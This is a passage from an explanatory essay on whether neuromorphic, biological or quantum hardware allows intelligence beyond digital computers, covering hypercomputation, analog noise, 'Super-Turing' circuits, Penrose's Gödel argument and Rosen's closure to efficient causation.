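# Whether Neuromorphic, Biological or Quantum Hardware Permits Forms of Intelligence That Digital Hardware Does Not

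## What would it mean for hardware to permit a different form of intelligence?

Artificial intelligence runs almost entirely on classical digital hardware, the conventional processors that store and transform information in discrete, error-corrected steps. Researchers are also building learning systems on other kinds of hardware. Neuromorphic chips imitate some feature of nervous systems, such as their pulsed signals or the placement of memory beside processing. Biological hardware is living tissue, usually neurons connected to electrodes. Quantum hardware holds information in the states of very small or very cold systems, such as single ions or superconducting circuits, and processes it by the rules of quantum mechanics. A learning system's substrate is the physical material and device in which it exists.

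The question is whether a system's hardware limits the kind of intelligence it can have. Intelligence here means adaptive intelligence, in which a system's responses change with experience in a way that improves its performance. Whether such a system is conscious is a separate question. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "permit", which can refer to doing what an ordinary processor does on a thousandth of the energy or to solving a problem that no digital computer could ever solve.

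### What the learner consists of

A bit is a unit of information that is either 0 or 1. A computer's working memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and a circuit reads it by comparing a voltage with a threshold. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical bit as a majority vote among many microscopic parts, such as the magnetic spins in one patch of a hard disk, so a few stray parts do not change its value. A digital neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. During training, a program calculates a new value for each weight, also in bits, and overwrites the old one. The idealised digital computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936 as a device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Real computers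 only approximate it because their memory is finite.

Neuromorphic designs are based on the nervous system. A spike is the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals, and a synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another, more or less strongly. Plasticity is the ability of connections, cells or components to change lastingly with activity. Some neuromorphic chips are fully digital and store their synapse strengths as bits. Others store them in the physical properties of a material. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physical learning systems, describes the crossbar, a grid of wires with a small memory device at every crossing. Each device stores a synapse strength as its conductance, which is how easily current passes through it. Training pulses change the conductance. In one type of device, they move gaps in a metal oxide's lattice so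 that a conducting filament forms. To get an answer, the operator applies voltages to the rows and measures the currents at the columns.

Experimenters have much less access to living tissue. A neural culture consists of living neurons on an electrode array that stimulates and records them, and a brain organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Both store memory largely in the strengths of their synapses, which change by the tissue's own rules. One such rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the relative timing of spikes in two connected neurons determines whether the synapse between them strengthens or weakens. Experimenters infer what the tissue has learned by decoding the spikes that the electrodes detect. The best arrays have thousands of channels, which is still few compared with the number of neurons, so most of what the tissue has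 learned is not recorded.

A qubit, the unit of quantum information, has two basis states like a bit but can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Measuring it gives either 0 or 1, with probabilities that the weights determine, and irreversibly changes its state. A register of *n* qubits can be in a superposition of all 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but measuring it yields a single string. In much of today's quantum machine learning, the lasting memory is classical. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which a quantum circuit with adjustable settings prepares a state, measurements estimate how well those settings perform, and a classical optimizer changes them. An ordinary computer stores the settings, which are typically rotation angles.

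### Changing values and changing structure

In the simplest form of adaptation, a system changes a stored value, as when a training pulse raises the conductance of one device in a crossbar. The wiring and the rule that decides when to send a pulse stay the same. A self-modifying system goes further and changes its own learning rule, program or physical structure. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that feeds through a network of tubes, changes its physical structure. In an experiment that Fischer and colleagues recount, researchers laid out oat flakes in the positions of major cities around Tokyo, and the organism grew a transport network that closely matched the real railway. Tubes that carry more flow grow wider, which resembles adjusting weights, but the organism also built the network itself.

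Digital machines store programs in the same memory as data, so software can rewrite its own learning rule without any change to the wiring. Digital hardware therefore allows self-modification. It is still an open question whether a learner gains anything when its physical structure changes as well.

### Four senses in which a substrate could matter

1. Computability: which functions a machine of that kind can compute at all, given unlimited time and memory.
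2. Scaling: how the time, memory and data that a learner needs grow with the size of the problem.
3. Fixed cost: differences in energy, speed and physical size that multiply the bill by roughly the same factor whatever the problem's size.
4. Handling: what anyone, including the learner, can do to the learner itself, such as copying, inspecting or repairing it.

Making each step faster is different from changing how the number of steps grows with problem size, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a method takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps on a problem of size *n*, and a machine performs a billion steps a second. At *n* = 100 the machine needs about 40 trillion years. Hardware a thousand times faster would still need about 40 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, and could solve problems only about ten units larger in the same time. If another substrate allowed a method that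 took *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, the same problem would take a thousandth of a second at the original speed. Data is also a resource, and sample efficiency is how well a learner performs after a given amount of experience. A substrate could in principle change how much experience a harder task requires.

How a system can be handled, including whether it can be copied, has little to do with how good its answers are. An engineer can copy the weights of a digital network exactly and run the copy on another machine. But no two organoids have the same structure, and an arbitrary unknown quantum state cannot be copied, according to the no-cloning theorem.

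Two kinds of hardware can use different amounts of energy per operation and still compute the same functions, as the crossbar shows. Suppose two rows carry voltages of 0.2 and 0.1, and the devices connecting them to one column have conductances of 3 and 5 in suitable units. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. By Kirchhoff's law, these currents add in the column, giving 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A digital processor gets the same result by multiplying and adding the numbers. Fischer and colleagues estimate roughly that an operation uses about 10<sup>−12</sup> joules on a graphics processor and between 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup> joules in such an array, so the array could use a thousandth of the energy or save none. Both compute the same function, and the digital processor is usually more precise.

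A crossbar finishes the whole sum in one step however large the grid, but it saves time by using more hardware. A grid that handles twice as many inputs and outputs needs four times as many devices. A digital chip with as many multipliers could make much the same trade, so the single step may not be an advantage in scaling.

Fixed overheads still matter because they determine which designs anyone can afford to build, and so can shape the forms of intelligence that actually exist. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, point out that deep neural networks flourished on graphics processors because both rely on multiplying large matrices. The human cortex, by an estimate they cite, spends about 35 times more energy on communication than on computation. They imagine creatures that evolved to think with laser light, for which long-distance signals would take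 little energy, and expect their brains to be organised very differently from ours. That is plausible, but it concerns which designs tend to arise, and gives no reason to think that a digital machine could not run the creatures' way of thinking, though doing so might be ruinously expensive.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, whatever the hardware is made of. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. Before erasure the bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is certainly in one, so the entropy of the memory falls by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature *T* takes *kT* ln 2 of heat. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay,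 Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the value at room temperature as 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules and reports that modern computers use about a billion times more. The limit applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that a machine can in principle acquire and store information reversibly, without having to release this heat.

Experimenters have reached Landauer's limit, though not with anything resembling a commercial chip. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory from a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, and in long, slow erasures the average heat settled at the limit. The measurements of ordinary memory cells in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) stayed above the limit even when the erasure was, in effect, infinitely slow. Part of the excess therefore comes from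 how the device holds its bit, and slower erasure will not remove it.

Neuser and colleagues calculate that the ideal minimum energy for erasure is the same for a qubit and a classical bit. Under realistic limits the qubit does worse, since it needs more exact control, larger energy gaps and more time. A classical bit's many parts can all cool at once, and because the majority sets the bit's value, errors in a few parts don't matter. This theoretical result covers only erasure, not the energy use of a whole quantum computation. Still, at a given temperature, substrates can differ only in how far above the minimum they operate. The billionfold gap is a very large but fixed factor in energy use, and closing it would not change what is computable.

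### Multiple realizability and medium independence

Philosophers have two easily confused terms for the idea that the material does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents multiple realizability as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind. Pain is the common example. Medium independence is a stronger condition, which a process meets if one can specify it without mentioning any particular physical material.

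In the comments on The Brains Blog's *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses a mousetrap to distinguish multiple realizability from medium independence. A mousetrap is multiply realizable because it can be made from a spring and a bar, or from a box with a one-way door. But every mousetrap has to hold a mouse, a particular sort of physical object, and this limits what the trap can be made of. Computation does not restrict its material in this way, so it is medium independent. Writing on The Brains Blog with Neal Anderson, Piccinini gives Morse code as the model case, since anything that allows short signals, long signals and pauses can carry it.

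Not everyone accepts that all computation is medium-independent. Corey Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that "medium independence" has two readings, and he has argued elsewhere that analog computation depends on its medium. Anderson and Piccinini reply that engineers can carry out the same analog operation, such as integration, in several media.

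Even where medium independence holds, any actual implementation depends on its medium for the energy each operation takes, the heat it gives off and the number of components that fit in a given space. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) observes in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. Chirimuuta uses the term "practical medium dependence" for systems whose full abilities nobody could feasibly reproduce in a fundamentally different material.

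### What counts as a fair comparison

A claim that one substrate learns better than another usually rests on a comparison between two learners. The comparison is evidence about the substrate only if both learners have the same task, information and amount of experience, and their builders tune them with equal effort.

The condition on tuning is the easiest to break without noticing. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) imagine 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models against a single classical model and publish only the best quantum result. In their simulation, the classical models are better on average, scoring 0.65 against 0.55, but the published quantum results average 0.74, which reverses the ranking without anyone cheating.

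The systems being compared can also have unequal access to information. Ji and colleagues note that apparent quantum advantages can disappear once the classical competitor gets comparable access to the data. Experience is hard to equate across substrates because living neurons work at tens to about a thousand events a second and a processor at around a billion. The same minutes of practice can therefore contain very different numbers of trials, so a careful study reports both the time and the number of trials. For claims about energy, Fischer and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether they counted only the tissue or chip, or the incubator, pumps and cooling as well.

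*Matched but Not Better* (Siraj, Habib and Ruban, 2026) comes close to meeting all four conditions. It compares two quantum classifiers with five classical ones on six medical datasets. Every model received the same four numbers per patient and the same 25 divisions into training and test data, and the researchers tuned both the quantum and the classical models. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Pooled over the datasets, one quantum classifier trailed its closest classical counterpart by 0.006. The researchers also tested for equivalence, since a study may find no difference only because it is too small, and found the two models equivalent to within 0.02. When they left one setting of the quantum model untuned, its scores dropped to between 0.48 and 0.59. All the quantum models were simulated on a digital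 computer, so the study compares methods of learning and does not measure the speed or energy use of a real quantum chip.

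## Can any physical learner compute something a digital computer cannot?

The greatest advantage a substrate could give a learner is the ability to compute a function that no digital computer can compute, however much time and memory it has. Such functions exist, and the standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop running. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "loops". H's answer about D would then be wrong, so H cannot exist. Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute.

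Uncomputability is a property of infinite families of questions. A finite list of questions about whether particular programs halt has a finite list of answers, and some digital program contains the right list, even if nobody knows which one. Any record of a learner's behaviour is finite, so no record could prove that the learner had computed something a digital computer cannot. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) recounts this objection and the reply that finite testing cannot fully verify an ordinary program either. The case that a particular device can compute more than a digital computer would therefore have to rest on a well-tested theory of how the device works.

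### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning any procedure that a person could follow mechanically, by fixed rules and without insight. Bournez and Pouly warn against the common belief that Turing's 1936 paper established limits on what any mechanism can do. The thesis is about following rules, and it does not settle whether some physical process might produce answers that no set of rules would.

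The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any physical machine can calculate, if the machine works on finite data under a finite program. *Hypercomputation* recounts the physicist David Deutsch's broader version, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised by finite means. These are claims about the universe, and they could turn out to be false. *Computing over the Reals* describes a stronger claim, the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any physical system is roughly as efficient as a Turing machine. A device could refute the extended thesis by being much faster on some family of problems, without computing anything a Turing machine cannot.

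*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports an objection by Konstantine Arkoudas to the idea that physics can settle the matter. He holds that computation involves interpreting physical states as symbols, and that interpretation is not a concept of physics. But once people have agreed which voltages count as 1 and which as 0, which outputs a device produces is a physical question.

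### Networks with infinitely precise weights

The best-known mathematical case for learners that can compute things Turing machines cannot comes from Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's 1990s work on recurrent neural networks. In a recurrent network, the neurons feed back into one another, so earlier inputs affect later responses. At each step, every neuron adds up its weighted inputs and clips the total to between 0 and 1. The network's computational power depends on the kind of numbers used as weights.

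With whole-number weights, the network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether brackets nested to any depth match, because that requires keeping a count with no upper limit.

With rational weights (fractions), the network has the same computing power as a Turing machine. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) sketches the proof, in which one neuron's activity encodes a stack of bits. Each bit becomes a base-4 digit, 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1, so the stack 1110 is 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256, or about 0.988. To read the top bit, the network multiplies this number by 4, subtracts 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which here gives 1. To remove that bit, it multiplies the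 number by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves about 0.953, the code for 110. Two such stacks can serve as the left and right halves of a Turing machine's tape. The construction assumes that a neuron's activity can be precise to as many base-4 digits as the stack has bits, however many that is, much as a Turing machine has an unlimited tape.

Real-number weights give the network more power than any Turing machine. A real number can have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a single weight can hold an infinite table of answers. For example, if all possible programs are numbered, the *n*th digit of the weight can be 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. A network with this weight solves the halting problem by extracting digits one at a time until it reaches the one it needs. For every yes-or-no question about strings of bits, some weight encodes the answers in the same way.

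This lookup is slow because there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of length *n*, and the network may have to read past all of them. If the number of steps may grow only as a fixed power of the input's length, networks with real weights can solve exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. A digital computer can solve the same problems in similar time if it receives an "advice" string for each input length, which is the same for every input of that length and not much longer than the input. The advice need not be computable. For example, if a string of *n* identical symbols represents the question of whether program number *n* halts, one bit of advice per length is enough to answer it, so P/poly contains uncomputable problems.

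Cabessa and Strozecki's account also shows that the network's extra power comes from the information in its weight. Only a number of digits proportional to *t* can affect a run of *t* steps, and a digital computer given those digits could imitate the run in a number of steps proportional to *t*<sup>3</sup>. An irrational weight such as √2 adds nothing to what is computable, because an ordinary program can produce its digits. The two researchers find an infinite series of levels between ordinary polynomial-time computation and P/poly, and a network's level depends on how far its weight can be compressed.

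It is hard to see how a learner could acquire a useful uncomputable weight. A training procedure that follows a computable rule, starting from computable weights and using computable data, can only produce computable weights. A weight set at random would almost certainly be uncomputable, since almost every real number is, but there would be no reason for its random digits to match the answers to the halting problem or to any other question.

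### Networks whose weights change

Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann extended the result to networks whose weights change while they run. This seems closer to biology, since synapses change with experience, and it appears to remove the need for an infinitely precise weight. Cabessa and Strozecki describe the model, in which the weights stay within fixed limits but can take a new value at every step. These "evolving" networks have the same power as networks with real-valued weights, even if only one weight changes and it only switches between 0 and 1.

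The network still relies on an infinite table of answers, but receives it over time, one bit of advice per step, through a changing weight. It pushes these bits into a neuron that serves as a stack, and that neuron still needs more precision as the stack grows. The sequence of weight values is an assumption of the model, which includes no learning rule to generate it. When Cabessa and Strozecki simulate the network on a Turing machine, every instruction is an ordinary computation except the one that fetches the weight values.

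If a computable learning rule set those values from the network's activity and computable inputs, a program could run the same rule, and the network could compute nothing that a digital computer cannot. The uncomputable information must therefore come from outside the learner. An environment might conceivably supply an uncomputable stream of bits, which the network could take in through plasticity, but a digital computer with a sensor could record the same stream in ordinary memory.

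### What noise does to precision

Real components are noisy, and noise destroys the digits these constructions depend on. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even an arbitrarily small amount of analog noise reduces such models to the power of finite automata. A neuron's activity has a limited range, and noise blurs neighbouring values together, so only finitely many values remain reliably distinct. For example, ten neurons with a thousand distinguishable values each have a large but finite number of joint states, 10<sup>30</sup>.

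Common kinds of noise limit what a network can compute even further. Maass and Sontag showed that a network with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. Gaussian noise is usually small but has no upper limit, so at every step it has some chance of moving the network from any state to any other. The memory of the first symbol fades with each step, and on a long enough string the network does little better than guessing.

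A real digital computer also has finite memory and is subject to noise, so these theorems do not show that analog hardware is weaker than digital hardware. The noise model that Maass and Orponen use includes noisy digital computation as a special case. In practice, the two kinds of hardware differ in the resources needed to add memory.

Suppose a circuit stores a number as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, with noise of about 1 millivolt. It can distinguish about 1,000 levels, and since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, the voltage holds about 10 bits. An eleventh bit requires twice as many levels, which the designer can get by doubling the range to 2 volts or halving the noise. Averaging repeated readings reduces independent noise by a factor of the square root of their number, so halving it takes four readings. Each further bit requires four times as many readings. The table shows how long this takes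 for a circuit that makes a million readings a second.

| Bits held | Noise allowed in a 1-volt range | Readings to average | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millivolt | 1 | 1 microsecond |
| 11 | 0.5 millivolts | 4 | 4 microseconds |
| 20 | about 1 microvolt | about 1 million | about 1 second |
| 30 | about 1 nanovolt | about 1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 40 | about 1 picovolt | about 10<sup>18</sup> | about 36,000 years |

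These figures are optimistic, because averaging removes only the noise in the readings and cannot restore a stored voltage that has drifted. Widening the range instead would take about 1,000 volts for 20 bits. A better way to gain 10 bits is to add a second 1-volt wire with the same millivolt of noise. Digital memory takes this approach to its limit by using many cells that hold one bit each. The hardware it needs grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the voltage range or number of readings needed to get those bits from a single wire grows exponentially.

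Randomness can also carry information, but extracting it is similarly demanding. Cabessa and Strozecki consider networks that contain a biased coin, whose probability of landing heads is a real number with digits that encode the answers. The network estimates this probability by tossing the coin. For a probability near one half, their procedure uses about 2.6 million tosses to extract 10 bits and about 10.5 million to extract 11. In polynomial time, such a network can obtain only a logarithmic amount of advice, which is far less than a real-valued weight provides but could still be uncomputable. If the probability is rational, the coin gives no such advice, and the network can solve only problems that a digital computer with a random-number generator can solve.

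The same obstacle limits physical measurement even without noise. Bournez and Pouly describe work by Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and colleagues on a computer that takes readings from a physical experiment. One such experiment uses a balance to compare an unknown mass with a known one. The closer the two masses are, the longer the balance takes to tip. If the time is inversely proportional to the difference, each further bit of the unknown mass doubles the wait. If the mass had uncomputable digits, the computer could in principle obtain uncomputable information, but only a few bits of it in any reasonable time.

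Bournez and Pouly also report a proposed general limit. Under this limit, a noisy physical system, even one that runs forever, can compute only what a digital machine could compute with memory equal to some fixed power of the system's own memory. Researchers have proved this for several kinds of system and noise, but not for physics as a whole.

### Continuous machines and quantum computers

Besides infinitely precise constants, another reason to suspect that analog machines might do more than digital computers is that they change continuously instead of in separate steps. Vannevar Bush's differential analyser, built in 1931, solved equations with connected mechanical integrators. In 1941 Claude Shannon, who had worked on the machine, published an idealised version called the General Purpose Analog Computer. It is a circuit of units that supply constants, add, multiply and integrate. Its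 behaviour always follows differential equations of the form *y*′ = *p*(*y*), where *y* is a list of changing quantities and *p* a list of polynomials.

In *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016), Bournez, Graça and Pouly proved that Shannon's analog computer is equivalent to a Turing machine in both what it can compute and how efficiently. The question sets the starting point of a curve, and polynomial differential equations determine its path. The answer is yes if the curve's first coordinate reaches 1 and no if it reaches −1.

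It was hard to define how long such a computation takes. One extra equation can make a continuous system run exponentially faster, so that by time 10 it reaches the point the original system would reach at about time 22,000. A different change fits the system's entire infinite future into less than two units of time. Some models can therefore complete infinitely many steps in finite time and solve uncomputable problems. Bournez and Pouly note that in many systems such a contraction seems to require infinite energy. To avoid the problem of defining time, Bournez, Graça and Pouly instead measured the length of the curve the system follows, which stays the same however fast the system moves along it. The problems that Shannon's computer solves in polynomial length are exactly those that a digital computer solves in polynomial time.

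The theorem matters for learning because a rule that adjusts weights continuously is a set of differential equations that includes the weights as variables. If those equations are polynomial and their constants and inputs are computable, a digital computer can calculate what the learner will do, including how its weights will change. The theorem assumes rational constants, so it does not rule out a machine with an uncomputable constant, and it does not cover quantum effects or general relativity.

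Quantum computers compute the same functions as classical ones. A classical computer can store the 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers that describe the state of *n* qubits, update them for each operation, and calculate the probability of every result to any desired precision. For 50 qubits that means about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, so the simulation quickly becomes impractical, but it remains possible in principle. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) treats the universal quantum computer as not hypercomputational. Quantum learners may still need less memory or data than classical ones, but that is a question of scaling.

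The known proposals for breaking the physical Church–Turing thesis depend on something that no one has reason to think a builder could obtain, such as an infinitely precise constant or infinitely many steps in a finite time. *Practical intractability* (2012) goes further and argues that any precise statement of the aims of physical hypercomputation runs into impossibilities under current physical theories. Bournez and Pouly see a use for proofs that a model can hypercompute, because such a proof usually identifies the assumption that makes the model unrealistic. Physicists could still discover a process that breaks the thesis.

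### Circuits described as "Super-Turing"

In 2025 two teams that shared several members described working circuits as "Super-Turing". The circuits are crossbars made of devices called synaptic resistors. In most crossbars an operator uses one kind of pulse to read a device and a stronger kind to change it, so using the network and training it are separate phases. The same kind of pulse can both read and change a synaptic resistor. A pulse on the input side alone drives a current through the device without changing its conductance. Matching pulses on the input and output sides change the conductance by switching the electrical orientation of small regions in a hafnium–zirconium oxide layer.

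Lee, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *HfZrO-based synaptic resistor circuit for a Super-Turing intelligent system*, define "Super-Turing" by this ability to learn while operating. They say the circuit is in "Turing mode" when its weights stay fixed and in "Super-Turing mode" when its weights change during use. They cite Siegelmann for the term, but their circuit does not use the uncomputable weights of her theory. They set its conductances to 1,000 distinct levels, which is about 10 bits, as in the 1-volt example. A digital computer can store weights at that precision and change them between any two steps of a computation. A Turing machine can do the same, since it can rewrite the part of its tape that holds the weights.

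In the main experiment, the circuit steered a simulated drone through strong, changing wind towards a target behind trees. The researchers compared it with 14 people who had never used the controls and with a neural network on a desktop computer. All three started without training. The average learning time was 4.4 seconds for the circuit, 6.6 seconds for the people and 127,568 seconds, or about 35 hours, for the network. The circuit reached the target in every trial, and the people reached it in 64% of theirs. The network always crashed.

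The network, however, used a different learning method. It had only 72 connections and no hidden layer, and it could not change during a flight. After each flight of about 30 seconds, the computer spent about 550 seconds on a reinforcement-learning calculation before the next flight. The circuit's rule changes each weight in proportion to the product of two signals. Updating the 64 devices of an eight-by-eight crossbar this way takes a few hundred arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor could easily perform during the flight. The researchers did not test a digital computer running the same rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of learning continuously.

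The figures for power use are better evidence that the material has an advantage. Lee and colleagues put the circuit's power use at 158 billionths of a watt and the computer's at 6.3 watts. The first figure excludes the interface electronics, and they estimated the second from the number of operations that the slower learning method needed. The true ratio is likely to be well below the reported 40 million or so, though it could still be large.

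Deo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing*, used the same definition and a circuit of four synaptic resistors to control the shape of a wing in a wind tunnel. In every trial, the circuit brought the wing out of a stall, in which the airflow over it breaks up and becomes chaotic. People succeeded in 20% of trials, and the neural network, which again learned only between runs, succeeded in none. The result suggests that learning without interruption helps in a rapidly changing environment, but it involves no uncomputable function.

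### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that the human brain already does something no computer can do. The philosopher John Lucas published an earlier version of the argument in 1961. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one by one.

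1. Suppose that all the methods by which mathematicians establish truths are equivalent to some formal system F.
2. Mathematicians can recognise that F captures their methods and that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that F cannot prove and that is true.
4. A sound system is consistent, so mathematicians who know that F is sound also know that G is true.
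5. They have then established a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first premise. Their methods are therefore not equivalent to any formal system.
6. Mathematicians think with their brains, so some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable.

Most critics reject the second premise. The brain might work by an algorithm too complicated for anyone to recognise as their own, or one whose soundness nobody could establish. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that the mind can never solve. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his own system until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. If human reasoning is sometimes inconsistent, Gödel's theorem places no such limit on a machine that imitates it.

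Penrose offered a second version of his argument, meant to avoid these difficulties. David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. If so, the contradiction cannot be evidence that the mind is not a computer. Computers have checked formal proofs of Gödel's theorem, so the ability to follow his reasoning does not separate people from machines either. A program can derive "if F is consistent, then G is true" for any suitable F, but neither a program nor a person can determine in general whether F is consistent.

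### The Penrose–Hameroff proposal

Even if the Gödel argument succeeded, it would not identify the uncomputable process. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed a candidate in the 1990s, called orchestrated objective reduction. It is mainly a theory of consciousness, but it includes a claim about computation that depends on several further premises.

- Microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help give cells their shape, can hold quantum superpositions inside neurons.
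- These superpositions last long enough to affect the firing of neurons.
- A superposition ends by itself when the gravitational difference between its alternatives becomes large enough. The expected time is about ħ/*E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with that difference.
- The choice between the alternatives is neither random nor computable, and the brain makes use of it.

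For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, which would match a common rhythm of brain activity, *E* must be about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules. The superposition must last that long without decoherence, in which disturbance from the environment in effect measures a quantum system and destroys its superposition.

In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions in two places at once, and collisions with other ions and with water would end the superposition in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. For a microtubule, Tegmark obtained about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, which is more than a hundred billion times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the superposition would need to last before collapsing.

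Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model. His superposition involved a disturbance travelling along the microtubule, while theirs involves slightly different shapes of the tubulin molecules, separated by a much smaller distance. With this and other changes, they calculated a coherence time of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, still at least 250 times too short. To close the gap, they conjectured that the surrounding ions, ordered water and a gel of the protein actin might protect the superposition and lengthen that time a thousandfold, but they reported no measurement of such long coherence in a living neuron. A calculation published in 2025 by Nick Mavromatos, Andreas Mershin and Dimitri Nanopoulos, using a different model, gave around 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds.

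*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock et al., 2024) reported that tubulin emits ultraviolet light more efficiently when assembled into microtubules, and attributed this to superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. That would be a quantum effect in a warm biological structure, but it involves brief excitations by light, which are very different from millisecond-long superpositions of protein shapes. In the same year, Khan and colleagues reported in *eNeuro* that rats given epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules contribute to the anaesthetic's action, but the explanation need not involve quantum states, because microtubules also transport materials within neurons.

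Longer coherence would not by itself let the brain compute anything a digital computer cannot. Even if microtubules worked as a quantum computer, they would compute only the functions a classical computer can, as all quantum computers do. The claim of uncomputability depends entirely on the last premise, about how a superposition collapses, and Penrose has given no detailed theory of what determines which outcome occurs. A related model of gravitational collapse predicts that charged particles should give off faint radiation. Donadi and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and ruled out the simplest version of the model. Penrose's own version does not predict the radiation, so the experiment did not test it.

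## Do living organisms adapt in ways no program can simulate?

Penrose looked for something uncomputable in the physics of the brain. Other theorists look for it in how living things are organised, so their arguments apply to bacteria as well as people and need no new physics. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) argued that an organism produces all the processes that produce it, and that no computable model can have this property. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that organisms find new uses for things, which no algorithm can do because its possibilities are fixed in advance. If either argument is right, living tissue can adapt in ways that no digital computer can reproduce, and the physical Church–Turing thesis is false.

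### Rosen's metabolism-repair system

Rosen began with the fact that an organism's parts wear out. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction without being changed by it, but every enzyme eventually breaks down and the cell must replace it. Whatever makes the enzyme also breaks down and must be replaced, so the chain of makers seems endless. Rosen's metabolism-repair system closes the chain into a loop of three steps.

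| Step | What goes in | What acts on it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | nutrients, A | *f* | products, B |
| Repair | products, B | Φ | *f* |
| Replication | *f* | B | Φ |

Everything in the third column also appears in the fourth, so the system produces everything that does the making within it. Only the nutrients come from outside. Rosen described this in Aristotle's terms, in which a thing's material cause is what it consists of and its efficient cause is what makes it. An organism takes in materials but is "closed to efficient causation".

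*Stability and robustness of asymptotic autocatalytic systems* gives a chemical example with three outside ingredients, S, T and U. S and T combine into ST, ST and U into STU, and S and U into SU. STU speeds up the reactions that form ST and SU, and SU speeds up the one that forms STU, so the system makes both catalysts it needs.

Rosen thought the replication step followed from the other two. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (Siekmann, 2017) shows that it is an extra assumption, which biologists would have to test on real cells. Few biologists doubt that organisms make their own catalysts, and *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) calls this part of Rosen's view uncontroversial. The dispute is about what it implies for computation.

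### Can a program be closed in the same way?

Rosen's argument that it cannot runs roughly as follows.

1. An organism is closed to efficient causation.
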